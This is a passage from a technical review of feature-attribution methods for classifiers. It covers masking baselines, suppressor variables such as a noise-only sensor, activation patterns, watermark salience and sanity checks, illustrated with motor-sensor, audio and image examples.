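Like the procedure of Bolaños and colleagues, all the methods masked 100-millisecond segments and fitted a simpler model to the effects. They used about 3,000 masked copies of each recording. The simpler model was a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a linear regression or a version of SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values. The masks were either zeros or random noise. The score for each combination of model and mask was again an AUC, the chance that a segment inside the sound ranked above one outside it.

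The random forest did best on all five tasks. For the word "little", every combination scored almost 1. Noise was the better mask for drums, and zeros were better for speech, music and dogs. Those three tasks used the same classifier, so the best mask may depend on the model more than on the sound. The samples were small, with 44 to 71 recordings per task, and included only recordings that the model had classified correctly.

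The researchers tried only the random forest with zeros on the emotional speech in which every "happy" utterance contained a cough. It located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. In a five-second utterance with half a second of coughing, about four of the other 45 segments would typically still outrank a given cough segment. Someone who listened to the top segments of several recordings could still find the problem. An engineer would also need a paired test, because in the example shown, a classifier trained without coughs gave the cough some weight too.

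The benchmark also casts doubt on a popular way to judge explanations when the right answer is unknown, which is to mask the highest-scoring segments and measure how far the output drops. SHAP was the best method for drums by that measure, but the worst when judged by how well it identified the correct location.

### What counts as absent

Zero is a common baseline, but it often doesn't represent the absence of a signal. Suppose an appliance draws 100 watts a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Researchers usually rescale such a series to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. "Off" then becomes −0.58, "on" becomes 1.73, and zero stands for 25 watts, which the appliance never draws.

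Rezaei and Liu show that this can put high scores on stretches where an appliance is off. One remedy is to shift the series so that its minimum is zero and keep the shift as an extra value, so the model still receives its usual input. For movements and heart traces, they instead explain the differences between successive values, so zero means "no change". The engineer has to know which meaning of zero fits the sensor.

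Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* that filling in zeros or the average training recording usually made little difference with SHAP. Where it did, they favour the average, although their two quality measures disagreed on GunPoint. For one recording from each of four datasets, *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) changed the set of replacement recordings ten times and kept everything else the same. The heatmaps from KernelSHAP, a standard version of SHAP, changed the most.

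The value used to replace part of a signal can itself be evidence for a class. If healthy motors produce flat signals, replacing any part of a "worn" recording with zeros makes it look healthier, while a "healthy" recording hardly changes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found such differences between classes across four datasets and several kinds of masks. The masks that seemed to work best overall often produced the largest differences.

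*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, used artificial data to compare masking results with the known locations of the features. The two often gave different answers about which class had the better explanations. An engineer should therefore try at least two kinds of masks and report the results separately for each class.

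Masking a frequency with a crude filter can leave new artefacts. *timeXplain* (2020) replaces a frequency band with the same band from a randomly chosen recording. For the motors, a random choice could put hum back in, so the engineer should take replacement bands from the bench without hum.

### How long the segments are

Scoring whole segments instead of single time steps saves much computing time. Papadeas and colleagues compared eight ways to place segment boundaries, using five datasets and four classifiers. The number of segments mattered more than how the boundaries were placed, and equal-length segments usually did as well as or better than the more elaborate alternatives.

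If segments differ in length, the software should divide each segment's score by its number of steps. Suppose a 100-step segment scores 0.4 and a 10-step segment scores 0.2. If every step gets its segment's full score, the long segment looks twice as important. After division, each step scores 0.004 in the long segment and 0.02 in the short one, which would make a brief spike much easier to see. This correction improved the quality measures in most cases with uneven segments.

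No segment length solves the problem of hum, however, because a segment long enough to contain all of it says nothing about location.

### Sufficient or necessary

A highlighted part of a recording can be *sufficient*, so that the model makes the same prediction from that part alone, or *necessary*, so that the prediction changes without it. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, argue that most explanation methods for time series look for sufficient parts and can therefore highlight redundant ones. Let $\hat{y}$ be the original prediction, $\hat{y}_{\text{keep}}$ the prediction from the highlighted part alone, and $\hat{y}_{\text{remove}}$ the prediction without it. Random values typical of the training data fill the gaps. The paper defines

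$$\mathrm{PS} = P(\hat{y}_{\text{keep}} = \hat{y} \mid \hat{y}_{\text{remove}} \neq \hat{y}), \qquad \mathrm{PN} = P(\hat{y}_{\text{remove}} \neq \hat{y} \mid \hat{y}_{\text{keep}} = \hat{y})$$

as the probabilities of sufficiency and necessity. The probability that both hold is $P(\hat{y}_{\text{keep}} = \hat{y},\ \hat{y}_{\text{remove}} \neq \hat{y})$.

The TimePNS method first learns to highlight a sufficient part of the series. It then changes hidden factors in a learned model of the series, works out how each change would affect later steps, and measures the drop in the classifier's confidence. This second stage shifts the highlighting towards necessary parts.

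Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with one recording from Epilepsy, a standard dataset, and three methods that each highlighted half of it. All three halves were sufficient. Removing them gave very different results:

| Method | Drop in confidence after removal |
|---|---|
| TimeX | 0.001 |
| TimeX++ | 0.514 |
| TimePNS | 0.740 |

The half that TimeX left out must also have been sufficient, since the prediction stayed the same when only that half was kept. TimePNS had the best overall precision-recall score on each of three artificial datasets with known answers. On one of them it scored 0.746, compared with 0.688 for TimeX. However, it never had the highest recall, so a reader who needs to find every suspicious region may prefer another method.

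Testing whether a feature is necessary can also mislead an auditor. If any one second of hum is enough for the model to predict "worn", no single second of a noisy recording is necessary, because the others still contain the hum. The same happens if the model can use either the hum or the echo of the room, because removing one leaves the other. A small drop in the model's score after removal therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut. In the horse example, erasing the mark roughly tested whether it was necessary, and pasting it onto a car tested whether it was enough to change the prediction. An audit should include both edits.

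### Which view for which artefact

The experiments above support the rows on the cough, the low-frequency noise and, more tentatively, the constant offset. The other rows follow from how the methods work.

| Artefact | View that can reveal it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Single point, such as a spike | Time | Uneven segments need their scores divided by length |
| Interval, such as a cough | Time | Zeros and noise as masks can give different answers |
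| Steady frequency, such as mains hum | Frequency, over the whole recording | Short recordings merge it with nearby machine frequencies |
| Frequency that comes and goes | Time-frequency | Short windows blur the frequency, long ones the timing |
| Amplitude: constant offset | Frequency, at zero | A zero baseline can exaggerate it |
| Amplitude: overall loudness | Neither | Needs a paired test with rescaled recordings |
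| Length or silence | Time, but only the silence | Needs a paired test with longer or shorter silence |
| Whole channel | Either, with a separate heatmap for each channel | Hum within one channel still needs the frequency view |

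## When attributions point to a noise channel

Even with a separate heatmap for each channel, the highest score can fall on a sensor that records nothing but noise. The pump's frame sensor is a suppressor, because the model uses it only to subtract hum from the bearing sensor's reading. An engineer who sees its high score may suspect that the hum is correlated with the label, although the frame sensor alone predicts the label no better than chance.

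### How large the weight on noise gets

Two real sensors never pick up exactly the same hum, and each adds some noise of its own. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out this more general case. Let $z$ be 1 for a worn bearing and −1 for a healthy one, with both equally common:

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

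The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normally distributed with mean zero and variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$. Their correlation $c$ measures how much of the noise the two sensors share.

The best classifier subtracts some multiple $b$ of the second reading from the first:

$$x_1 - b\,x_2 = z + (\eta_1 - b\,\eta_2)$$

The signal $z$ comes through whole whatever $b$ is, so the best $b$ is the one that leaves the least noise. The variance of the remaining noise is $s_1^2 - 2bcs_1s_2 + b^2s_2^2$. It is lowest at $b = cs_1/s_2$, where it equals $s_1^2(1-c^2)$. Scaling the two weights so that their squares sum to 1 gives the paper's result:

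$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

The ratio of the weights depends only on the noise. If the sensors share no noise ($c = 0$), there is nothing to subtract and the frame sensor gets no weight. As $c$ approaches 1 or −1, the classifier can remove nearly all the noise and its accuracy approaches 100%. The frame sensor gets the larger weight whenever $|c|\,s_1$ exceeds $s_2$, so a sensor that records the shared noise only faintly needs a large weight to cancel the noise in the other sensor.

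With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 for the bearing sensor and −0.71 for the frame sensor. Subtraction lowers the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288. The accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the remaining noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| Sensors used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bearing only | 87% |
| Frame only | 50% |
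| Both | 97% |

So the sensor that is useless by itself gets the slightly larger weight. If the variances are 1 and 0.15 and the correlation is −0.8, its weight is positive and more than twice the other sensor's.

The same thing can happen between two moments in a recording from one sensor. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a classifier that can detect a brain's response to a stimulus by subtracting the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it. This puts a large weight on a period before the response began. Similarly, a motor model that uses the second before start-up as a baseline could produce a heatmap with a high score while the motor is standing still.

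### What each method gives the hum sensor

For a linear model the gradient is just the weights, so it scores the frame sensor at −0.71.

Feature removal measures how much worse the model gets without a feature. The simplest version sets the feature's weight to zero. Measuring the damage as the rise in squared error between label and output, Wilming and colleagues obtain

$$e_1 = 2\alpha - \alpha^2 + \alpha^2 s_1^2(2c^2 - 1), \qquad e_2 = \alpha^2c^2s_1^2$$

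which comes to 1.02 for the bearing sensor and 0.25 for the frame sensor. *Permutation importance* instead shuffles one sensor's readings between recordings:

$$e_1 = 2\alpha + 2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2, \qquad e_2 = 2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$$

The frame sensor's score doubles to 0.51 because a shuffled reading fails to cancel the hum that is there and also adds hum from another recording. Accuracy likewise falls further when the frame readings are shuffled (from 97 to 81 per cent) than when the sensor is removed (from 97 to 87 per cent).

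Shapley values depend on what the software fills in for an absent sensor. Suppose a worn bearing gives readings of 1.5 and 0.5. If the software fills in the average regardless of the other sensor, each score is the weight times the reading, or 1.05 and −0.36. If it averages over the values that are likely given the other sensor, the frame sensor's score becomes

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,w_2x_2 + \alpha c^2\,h(x_1)\,\big]$$

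where $h(x_1)$ is the noise to be expected in the bearing sensor given its reading. The score is now only −0.06, but it depends on both sensors. If the frame sensor had read exactly zero, it would have scored 0.12, because a quiet frame sensor makes it less likely that the high bearing reading is hum.

A Shapley value can also divide up $R^2$, the share of the label's variance that a model explains. With ordinary least-squares models, adding the frame sensor raises $R^2$ from 0.56 to 0.78, and the sensor gets half the increase, 0.11. The formula in *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives −0.11 instead because its weight vector has a fixed length. A common shortcut avoids retraining by multiplying each weight in the full model by that sensor's correlation with the label. This gives the frame sensor exactly zero, but Martin and Haufe caution that the zero holds only for this example and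 approximation.

*Counterfactual explanations* give the smallest change in the inputs that would reverse the model's decision. For a bearing reading of 1.5 and a frame reading of 0.5, that change is to lower the bearing reading to 1.01 and raise the frame reading to 1.00 by adding hum.

The table lists the main scores, including one from the method described next. The methods use different scales, so only the two numbers within a row can be compared with each other.

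| Method | Bearing sensor | Frame sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Feature removal | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Shapley, sensors filled in separately | 1.05 | −0.36 |
| Shapley, sensors filled in given each other | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| Activation pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

### The activation pattern

A weight shows how to extract a signal, which is a different matter from where the signal is. Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction for brain recordings. A surgeon deciding where to cut has to know which regions take part in a function, while a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate only has to decode the recordings accurately. Their *activation pattern* converts a linear model's weights $W$ into a map of where the extracted signal appears:

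$$A = \Sigma_x\,W\,\Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ that of the model's outputs. With a single output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and that output. For the frame sensor, the two contributions cancel:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, f) = w_1cs_1s_2 + w_2s_2^2 = \alpha cs_1s_2 - \alpha cs_1s_2 = 0$$

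The model subtracts just enough hum that its output has zero covariance with the frame reading. For the bearing sensor, the covariance is $\alpha\,(1 + s_1^2(1-c^2)) = 0.91$. Wilming and colleagues' formula leaves out the 1, the variance of the signal itself, but this doesn't affect the zero covariance for the frame sensor.

In a larger simulation, Haufe and colleagues created 100 datasets with 64 channels each, in which a distractor was much stronger than the signal. The activation patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true location of the signal, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the weights. Forcing most weights to zero, a popular way to make models easier to read, gave a correlation of 0.65. The covariance between each channel and the label did as well as the activation patterns, and it needs no model. Activation patterns are worth computing when the question is about a particular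 model's output.

The pattern can't show which channels the model uses. The pump's motor current would get a nonzero pattern because it rises with wear, although the model doesn't use it. The frame sensor gets zero, although the model is worse without it. The pattern also doesn't distinguish a fault from an artefact that occurs with it. If all the worn motors ran on the test bench with hum, the hum channel would have a nonzero pattern, just as a channel with real signs of wear would.

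The exact zero also requires a model that subtracts the right amount of noise. If the frame sensor's weight were half as large, it would get 0.18. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise looking at a pattern only together with the model's accuracy.

In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) replied that weights are often more trustworthy than these examples suggest, because they have weak signals and strong noise. They took five minutes of resting activity from electrodes in one patient's brain, added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels and trained two kinds of linear classifier. Channels without the signal ranked too high only when the signal was weak, and even then they seldom reached the top ten. When the signal was strong, testing each channel separately also produced false positives.

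The recordings were real, but the researchers had already filtered out mains hum and subtracted the average of all channels, as is standard for such data. This removes much of the shared noise that makes a suppressor useful. In the two-sensor model, a stronger signal doesn't change the ratio of the optimal weights, so the improvement with stronger signals probably has to do with how their classifiers were fitted, since a classifier that already separates the classes gains little from subtracting noise. Raw motor recordings with hum in every channel are closer to Haufe and colleagues' examples.

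### Should an explanation mention the hum?

Haufe and colleagues, in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that it should not. They want attribution methods to have the *statistical association property*, which means that a feature $x_j$ may get a nonzero score $e_j$ only if it is statistically dependent on the label:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

This is a minimum requirement, since a method that scored every feature zero would also meet it.

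The argument depends on how people read explanations. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, imagine a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker for it whose normal level differs between the sexes. Sex is then a suppressor, like age in the blood-pressure example, but a clinician who sees a high score for it may well conclude that one sex is more at risk. Similarly, in hiring, a high score for a protected attribute could mean that the model discriminates or that it removes the attribute's influence from another input. Removing the attribute to see whether accuracy falls won't show which is true, because accuracy can fall in both cases.

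The same paper tested common methods on artificial images of 64 pixels, in which the signal and distractor overlapped in one corner. LIME and permutation importance separated label-related pixels from the rest with an AUC of only about 0.6, while the activation pattern came close to 1. SHAP and LRP were in between. Some methods gave more importance to a corner that contained only the distractor than to one that contained only the signal.

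But those results depend on the association requirement, because only pixels related to the label counted as correct, even though the classifiers used the distractor pixels. *Regional Explanations* (2026) instead counts a variable as important in its evaluation if it has a nonzero coefficient in the formula behind the prediction. By that standard, a score of zero for the frame sensor would be an error.

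Reporting what the model uses has practical benefits. If the frame sensor's cable fails and the sensor reads zero, accuracy drops from 97 to 87 per cent. If someone moves the sensor next to another machine with an equally strong but unrelated hum, accuracy drops to 81 per cent. A maintenance team that had read "importance: zero" would have no reason to protect the sensor, and a buyer would have no reason to choose it. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) reports that ranking variables by their correlation with the target works less well than ranking them by measures that take the other variables into account, especially when suppression hides a variable's value.

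*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that whether correlated inputs distort an importance score depends on what the score is for. That seems right, and Haufe and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs a list of everything the model uses. Someone who maintains the sensors needs that list too, while someone trying to learn where wear shows up in the recordings needs the association definition. The association definition has the stronger case for heatmaps as people commonly read them, because few readers will guess that the model may use a highlighted channel only to subtract noise from another.

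### Features that matter only together

The association requirement also has a weakness when features are informative only in combination. Suppose a fan has a switch at each end of a hall, and flipping either one turns it on or off. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, knowing the position of one doesn't help predict whether the fan is running, even though the two positions together determine it. Under the requirement, both switches would have to score zero.

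Although Haufe helped develop the requirement, Martin and Haufe use a similar example to argue that looking at one feature at a time isn't enough. They propose using a causal graph to keep credit for such combinations without crediting suppressors.

Their main example is a blood sugar test after breakfast. Blood sugar $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$, on whether the patient has diabetes, $Y$ (1 or 0), and on random variation $U$:

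$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Shapley values that fill in absent features from those present count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, even though the two are unrelated. This happens because, once blood sugar is known to be high, a large breakfast offers another explanation for it. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, like blood sugar ($G$) here, a *collider*. Holding a collider at its observed value creates an association between its causes, which is how a suppressor gets its importance.

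Martin and Haufe replace observing the other features $S$ with setting them, in the sense of the $do$ symbol in the causal concept effect:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

Setting the blood sugar cuts its links to breakfast and diabetes, so the false association disappears. Breakfast scores zero, and its help in correcting the reading counts towards blood sugar instead. For the pump, the frame sensor would score zero and the bearing sensor would get the credit for the cleaned signal. The two fan switches keep their credit because they control the fan.

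The method requires someone to supply the causal graph or infer it under strong assumptions, and it assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the others. It also needs two fitted models for every feature and every combination of other features. Martin and Haufe tested it on small tables of data with up to eight features, far fewer than in a recording with thousands of time steps.

### Beyond linear models

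Most of the evidence on non-linear models comes from images. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) trained networks to recognise T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds, in one linear and three non-linear tasks. One background had independent noise at every pixel. Another was smoothed to make neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels next to a block could help a network subtract the noise on it. Across sixteen attribution methods, explanations were usually worse on the smoothed background.

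Suppression may not account for all of that drop. The researchers adjusted the strength of the blocks to keep the tasks solvable but not too easy, and in three of the four tasks the blocks had a lower weight in the smoothed images. In the task that multiplied block and background, the weight fell from 0.64 to 0.04. A fainter block could be harder to locate even without suppression.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the activation pattern to neural networks, did well on the linear task but less well on most of the non-linear ones, especially when the blocks moved around. Patterns that depend on averages over the training data suit signals in a fixed place, so a fault that can occur at any time in a recording would probably cause the same difficulty. Haufe and colleagues report better results from two newer extensions, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, which have the statistical association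 property under certain conditions.

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines a different remedy, decorrelating the inputs. In the two-sensor example, a symmetric transformation of this kind mixes the sensors, so the second new channel no longer corresponds to the frame sensor. That channel has a correlation of −0.32 with the label, so a high score on it is no longer a false positive. Subtracting the frame signal from the bearing signal before training would keep the channels recognisable, but the engineer would have to know beforehand which sensor records only noise.

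Suppression can't explain every high score on an artefact. Clark and colleagues note that even a watermark could get a high score only because it is a suppressor, and they tested that explanation against salience. When the suspected artefact is hum, an engineer can distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut by running the paired test two ways. In the two-sensor model, adding 0.5 to the frame reading alone lowers the output by 0.36. Adding 0.5 to both readings, as a louder fan would, changes it by less than 0.01. A model that had learned hum as a sign of wear would respond to the second edit as well. The hum has to reach both sensors in its usual proportions, so the engineer should record it from both at once.

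## When attributions highlight whatever stands out

A watermark is brighter than the picture around it and has sharp edges, so an attribution method may give it a high score whatever the model has learned. *Salience* is how strongly a part of the input stands out, by size or contrast. In February 2026, Clark and colleagues tested whether salience or learning explains the scores on watermarks like the one in the horse pictures.

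### One watermark, three training sets

The experiment used 9,600 pictures, half of cats and half of dogs, some with a light, translucent logo near the top. In the confounded training set, 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats had the logo. In the balanced set, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and the third set had no logos. Clark and colleagues trained 25 small convolutional networks on each set and tested them on all three kinds of data. The table gives the average AUC.

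| Training set | Tested on confounded data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No marks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks did much worse once the mark was no longer correlated with dogs, so they had learned the shortcut. If attributions show what a model has learned, they should differ clearly between these networks and the balanced ones.

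Clark and colleagues made heatmaps of every test picture with and without the mark. They then calculated the *relative importance on the watermarked area* (RIW):

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|}$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, $W$ is the set of $D_w$ pixels the mark covers, and $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture. An RIW of 1 means that the marked pixels get the same average importance as the picture as a whole. The mark covers 12 per cent of the picture, so an RIW of 2 means that it gets about 24 per cent of the total importance.

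Each possible explanation for a high score predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Predicted RIW |
|---|---|
| Informativeness: the mark predicts the label | Much higher for confounded networks, even on pictures without the mark, because its absence is informative too |
| Suppression: the network subtracts the mark | Much higher for balanced networks than for those trained without marks |
| Novelty: the mark is unfamiliar | High only for marked pictures in networks trained without marks |
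| Salience: the mark stands out | High for marked pictures in all networks, with small differences between training sets |

The fifth possibility was that none of these explanations would fit, or that several would apply together.

### What raised the scores

The next table shows the average RIW for marked pictures, calculated from the published figures for cats and dogs. LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation; LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients, and Deconvolution passes only positive signals back through the network. The last two rows involve no model. The edge filter compares each pixel with its four neighbours, and the raw picture serves as its own heatmap.

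| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No marks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Raw picture | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For pictures without the mark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2 with every method. Across all three training sets, whether a picture had the mark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. The difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2 to 3 per cent.

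That last figure understates the effect of training because it pools pictures with and without the mark, and the large gap between those two groups obscures other differences. For marked pictures alone, a rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors gives about 10 per cent for Integrated Gradients and just under 20 per cent for LRP-αβ. Both figures are still too low for anyone to recognise a confounded network from a single heatmap.

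The highest scores came from networks trained without marks, which contradicts the informativeness explanation. Novelty probably contributed, and Clark and colleagues don't rule it out. Some of the high scores may also be correct, since the mark could affect the output even though no shortcut existed. These networks' AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the marks were on dogs, so the unfamiliar mark seems to have pushed their output towards "cat". Clark and colleagues did not measure how much the mark changed the output for each picture.

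The balanced networks provide clearer evidence that attributions highlight whatever stands out. Their AUC hardly changed with the marks, yet most attribution methods gave the marked area about 1.7 times the average importance, the same as an edge filter that does not use the network.

### Inverted colours and changed lightness

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 meant darkest and 0 meant brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and the confounded networks learned the shortcut just as well: their AUC was 0.92 and fell to 0.78 on balanced data. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the mark now lowered the RIW for all three training sets. With Integrated Gradients, it lowered the RIW for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution still gave the mark a higher score throughout, as did LRP-αβ for at least the confounded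 networks and those trained without marks.

Inverting the colours leaves the edges equally sharp, so edges can't explain the reversal. Several of the methods must therefore respond strongly to the stored pixel values.

A second study changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded training set, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were brighter. The networks' AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, a stronger sign of a shortcut than in the watermark study.

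Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not lightness had predicted the label in training. The gap was somewhat wider for the networks trained on data where it had. The fifth method, deconvolution, gave more sensible results, with lightness gaining importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the networks that had learned to use it.

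### Multiplying by the input

Integrated Gradients multiplies the input's distance from the baseline by the average gradient along the path between them. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls these factors the delta and the cumulated gradients. Only the gradients depend on the model, so an input far from the baseline can get a high score even if the model is not very sensitive to it.

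A simpler method, gradient × input, multiplies each input by its gradient. According to *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023), researchers have used it to explain a model that detects heart attacks from heart traces. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that this method and LRP both implicitly use a baseline of zero. In some common networks, LRP-ε gives the same result as gradient × input. This helps explain why LRP-ε reversed with the colours. Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the input, which fits its different behaviour in both studies.

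Multiplying the gradient by the input's difference from a baseline can also hide a decisive reading. Suppose a pipe's pressure $x$ is normally 4 bar and falls to 0 when the pipe bursts, and a model's alarm score is $4 - x$. With a baseline of zero, the burst reading gets an attribution of $(0 - 0) \times (-1) = 0$. With the normal pressure as the baseline, it gets $(0 - 4) \times (-1) = 4$. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is near zero, and here only the normal pressure does that. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) shows the same problem in images, where a black baseline mostly hides dark objects.

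*TIMING* (2025) notes that the baseline for time series is typically zero. When readings are standardised, zero is the average, so large departures in either direction are magnified and readings near the average get almost no score. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) found this pattern in the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection with three variables. With the average state as the baseline, all three variables received little importance when the system was near the centre of its range.

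Frequency heatmaps have this problem too. In the LRP formula that Vielhaben and colleagues use, each frequency's score includes its strength in the recording as a factor, so loud hum can stand out even if the model responds to it only weakly.

### A harmless spike and a decisive dip

Suppose a standardised recording is zero except for a dip of −0.5, which indicates a leak, and a spike of 10 that lasts two time steps. The model's leak score is

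$$f(x) = -2x_{\text{dip}} + 0.15x_{\text{spike 1}} - 0.15x_{\text{spike 2}}$$

| | Dip | Spike, first step | Spike, second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Gradient | −2 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The output is 1. It would fall to 0 without the dip but stay at 1 without the spike. Yet both steps of the spike rank above the dip in a heatmap of absolute values, even though the model's weight on each of those steps is about a thirteenth as large as its weight on the dip.

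With their signs included, the spike's two scores add up to zero, so the spike has no net effect on the output. If both small weights were positive, the spike would raise the output by 3 and its high score would be justified. A high score on a large spike is therefore not always a mistake, but a heatmap without signs looks the same in both cases.

A model can also learn to ignore spikes almost completely, so the multiplication has little to magnify. Clouds, for example, cause large peaks in satellite measurements of the ground. *Self-attention for raw optical Satellite Time Series Classification* (2019) reports that the gradient nearly vanished at these peaks in some networks, while in others the peaks still affected the prediction.

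### How far the result reaches

Clark and colleagues tested only images and one standard type of convolutional network, so results could differ for other data and architectures. They used default settings for every method. The LRP-αβ defaults match the settings used in the horse study, so the result is directly relevant to that example. Better settings might help, but choosing them usually requires knowing which parts of the input matter.

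Dropping the signs may have affected the result more. A confounded network should consistently push marked pictures towards "dog", but in a balanced network the mark's positive and negative scores may largely cancel, as they do for the spike. Clark and colleagues removed this difference in their main analysis by using absolute values and pooling cats and dogs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well signed heatmaps for a particular class would separate the two kinds of network.

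Also, none of the five methods works by removing parts of the input, as the masking methods for audio do. The cough classifier trained without coughs suggests that methods of this kind may have the same problem.

Other image experiments show that attributions can follow what a model has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) placed two objects in each picture and trained one model to recognise the first and another to recognise the second. The heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label. This is an easier test than one with a faint shortcut beside a cat or dog, because the two competing signals are both strong.

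Attributions can also give too little importance to an artefact on which a model depends almost entirely. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) shuffled the labels of bird pictures and then added an artefact, such as a watermark or blur, to one class. Only the artefact predicted the label, so a network with over 95 per cent accuracy had to be using it. Nearly all the importance should have fallen on the altered area, but none of the five attribution methods consistently put it there. The best, SHAP, put 69 per cent there when the area covered 40 per cent of the picture.

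There appears to be no published reply to Clark and colleagues, and no repetition of their experiment with time series.

### Randomising the model

An older check is to see whether a heatmap changes when the model no longer contains what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with image models by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output layer, and, separately, by training networks on shuffled labels. A method whose heatmaps stay the same can't be explaining what the network learned.

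The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, which removes negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed when the weights did and looked much like the output of an edge detector.

The result for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on whether the attribution scores kept their signs. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the absolute scores still correlated with the original ones. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

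Suppose, for example, that a tenth of the steps in a recording read 1 and the rest read 0, and that two linear models have independent, normally distributed weights with a mean of zero. The expected covariance between their gradient × input heatmaps is zero. But the absolute values of the heatmaps have a correlation of about 0.61, because both models give nonzero scores to the same steps and zero to the rest.

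However, randomisation is a poor way to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that random noise can score very well, because two noisy heatmaps have nothing in common. It also reports that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect of covering parts of a picture better than the gradient methods did. Binder and several of his co-authors helped develop LRP, so they have a stake in the question, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on that.

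They also show that a network can keep much of its behaviour when only some layers have random weights. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising one layer may barely change the output, and a good heatmap should barely change either. So the engineer should confirm that the output has changed before rejecting a method because its heatmap stayed the same.

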